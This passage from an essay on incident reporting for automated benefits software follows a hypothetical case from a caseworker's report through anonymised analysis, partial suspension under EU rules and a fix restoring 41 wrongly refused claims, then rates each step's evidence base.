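| Inputs at that moment | The software | Later updates may overwrite them |
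| Why the output looked wrong | The caseworker | To compare the record with the actual situation |
| What the caseworker did next | The caseworker, if willing | To find the override or workaround in the data |

The caseworker types only two sentences, reporting that the form lists £420 but the screen shows nothing, and that a colleague had a similar case last week. This takes about a minute, and the caseworker does not have to explain why the field is blank. Keeping the original output is essential because the corrected file will show no sign of the error. Apolitical gives a comparable example from American policing, where agencies can configure Axon's report-writing software to keep the AI-generated draft so that a reviewer can compare it with the officer's final version.

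The report goes to an independent body. Its intake staff replace the caseworker's name with a code, store the claimant's details separately, and send the code to the caseworker with an acknowledgement the same day. An analyst can use the code to ask the caseworker questions through a secure mailbox.

Removing the reporter's name is not enough to hide their identity, because the council's logs show who opened each case. If the analyst asked for the log of that case alone, a manager could quickly identify the reporter. The analyst therefore asks for the records of all 1,000 claims the council has processed since the software's last update three weeks earlier. Thirty caseworkers handled these claims. The council holds the records and the provider holds the history of changes to the software, so their contract must give the analyst access to both.

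The share of claims with recorded childcare costs has fallen from 22 per cent before the update to 9 per cent since. In a batch of 1,000 claims, that is 90 where the analyst would have expected about 220. A search of the original forms finds 130 claims with costs that never reached the software. The council had renamed a field in its online form, but the updated software still used the old name. Since many claimants have no childcare costs, the schema allowed the field to be blank and raised no alert. A drift statistic for this field could have caught the fall, but nobody had set one up.

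On the fourth day, the analyst tells the council and the provider. The council has already given a benefits manager authority to suspend the software, and the manager sends every claim with childcare costs to staff for a manual decision. Other claims continue as before. This partial suspension limits the disruption, but Article 26 refers to suspending the use of the system and does not mention partial suspension. Once the high-risk rules apply, the manager would need legal advice on whether a partial suspension was enough.

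The provider saves a copy of the faulty version before changing anything. If the wrong refusals breached laws protecting fundamental rights, the fault would be a serious incident, and the provider would have to inform the authorities before making a change that could hamper their investigation. Engineers then correct the field name and run the 130 claims through both versions. The new version reverses 41 refusals. It also leaves the decisions on a sample of unaffected claims unchanged, which suggests the correction has not caused a new problem.

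The provider releases the correction on the ninth day and warns the other 13 councils, some of which may have renamed the same field. The first council reopens the 41 refusals and pays what it owes. The caseworker receives a message giving the cause, the number of people affected and the date of the fix. The council also tells all its staff that the software's results for childcare have changed, without saying who reported the fault.

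The reply would matter just as much if the caseworker had been wrong. The software might have left the field blank because the childcare provider was unregistered, so its fees did not count. An analyst who explained this would help the caseworker send better reports, and might also persuade the software vendor to display "does not qualify" instead of an empty box.

### Evidence, analogy and guesswork

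Nobody has tested the complete arrangement in this example. Some parts have supporting evidence, while others come from aviation or are untested suggestions.

| Feature | Basis | Main support or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the system's inputs | Untested | The Allegheny researchers suggested it, but it might lead staff to check the original files less |
| Reporting takes a minute | Evidence from a related task | Tucker's experiments found that nurses' suggestions depended on how easy a workaround was |
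| The worker says what looked wrong | Direct evidence | Override comments helped researchers to find faulty hospital alerts |
| An outside body removes names | Analogy | ASRS attracts many reports, mostly from regulated and unionised workplaces |
| The analyst requests logs in batches | Untested | It follows from how easily logs could identify a reporter |
| One report prompts a search of the logs | Evidence from individual cases | It exposed the extent of several Horizon bugs |
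| A named manager can suspend the system | Legal duty and reasoning | EU law will require suspension in some cases, but no study here measures its effect |
| The worker gets a reply | Weak evidence | Better feedback was one part of an Australian package that increased reporting |
| Other deployers receive a warning | Analogy | ASRS alerts have led to corrections, but ASRS cannot enforce them |

The batch request is the feature most likely to fail in a small workplace. A caseworker who reports a fault is reasonably hard to identify among thirty colleagues, but in an office of two, a manager could guess who had reported it whichever records the analyst requested. The independent body could protect the caseworker better by waiting until it could request records from several councils at once, but the software would meanwhile continue to refuse people who were entitled to the benefit. The body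 should therefore agree with the caseworker how long it may wait, and explain before the caseworker sends the report that it cannot guarantee anonymity.
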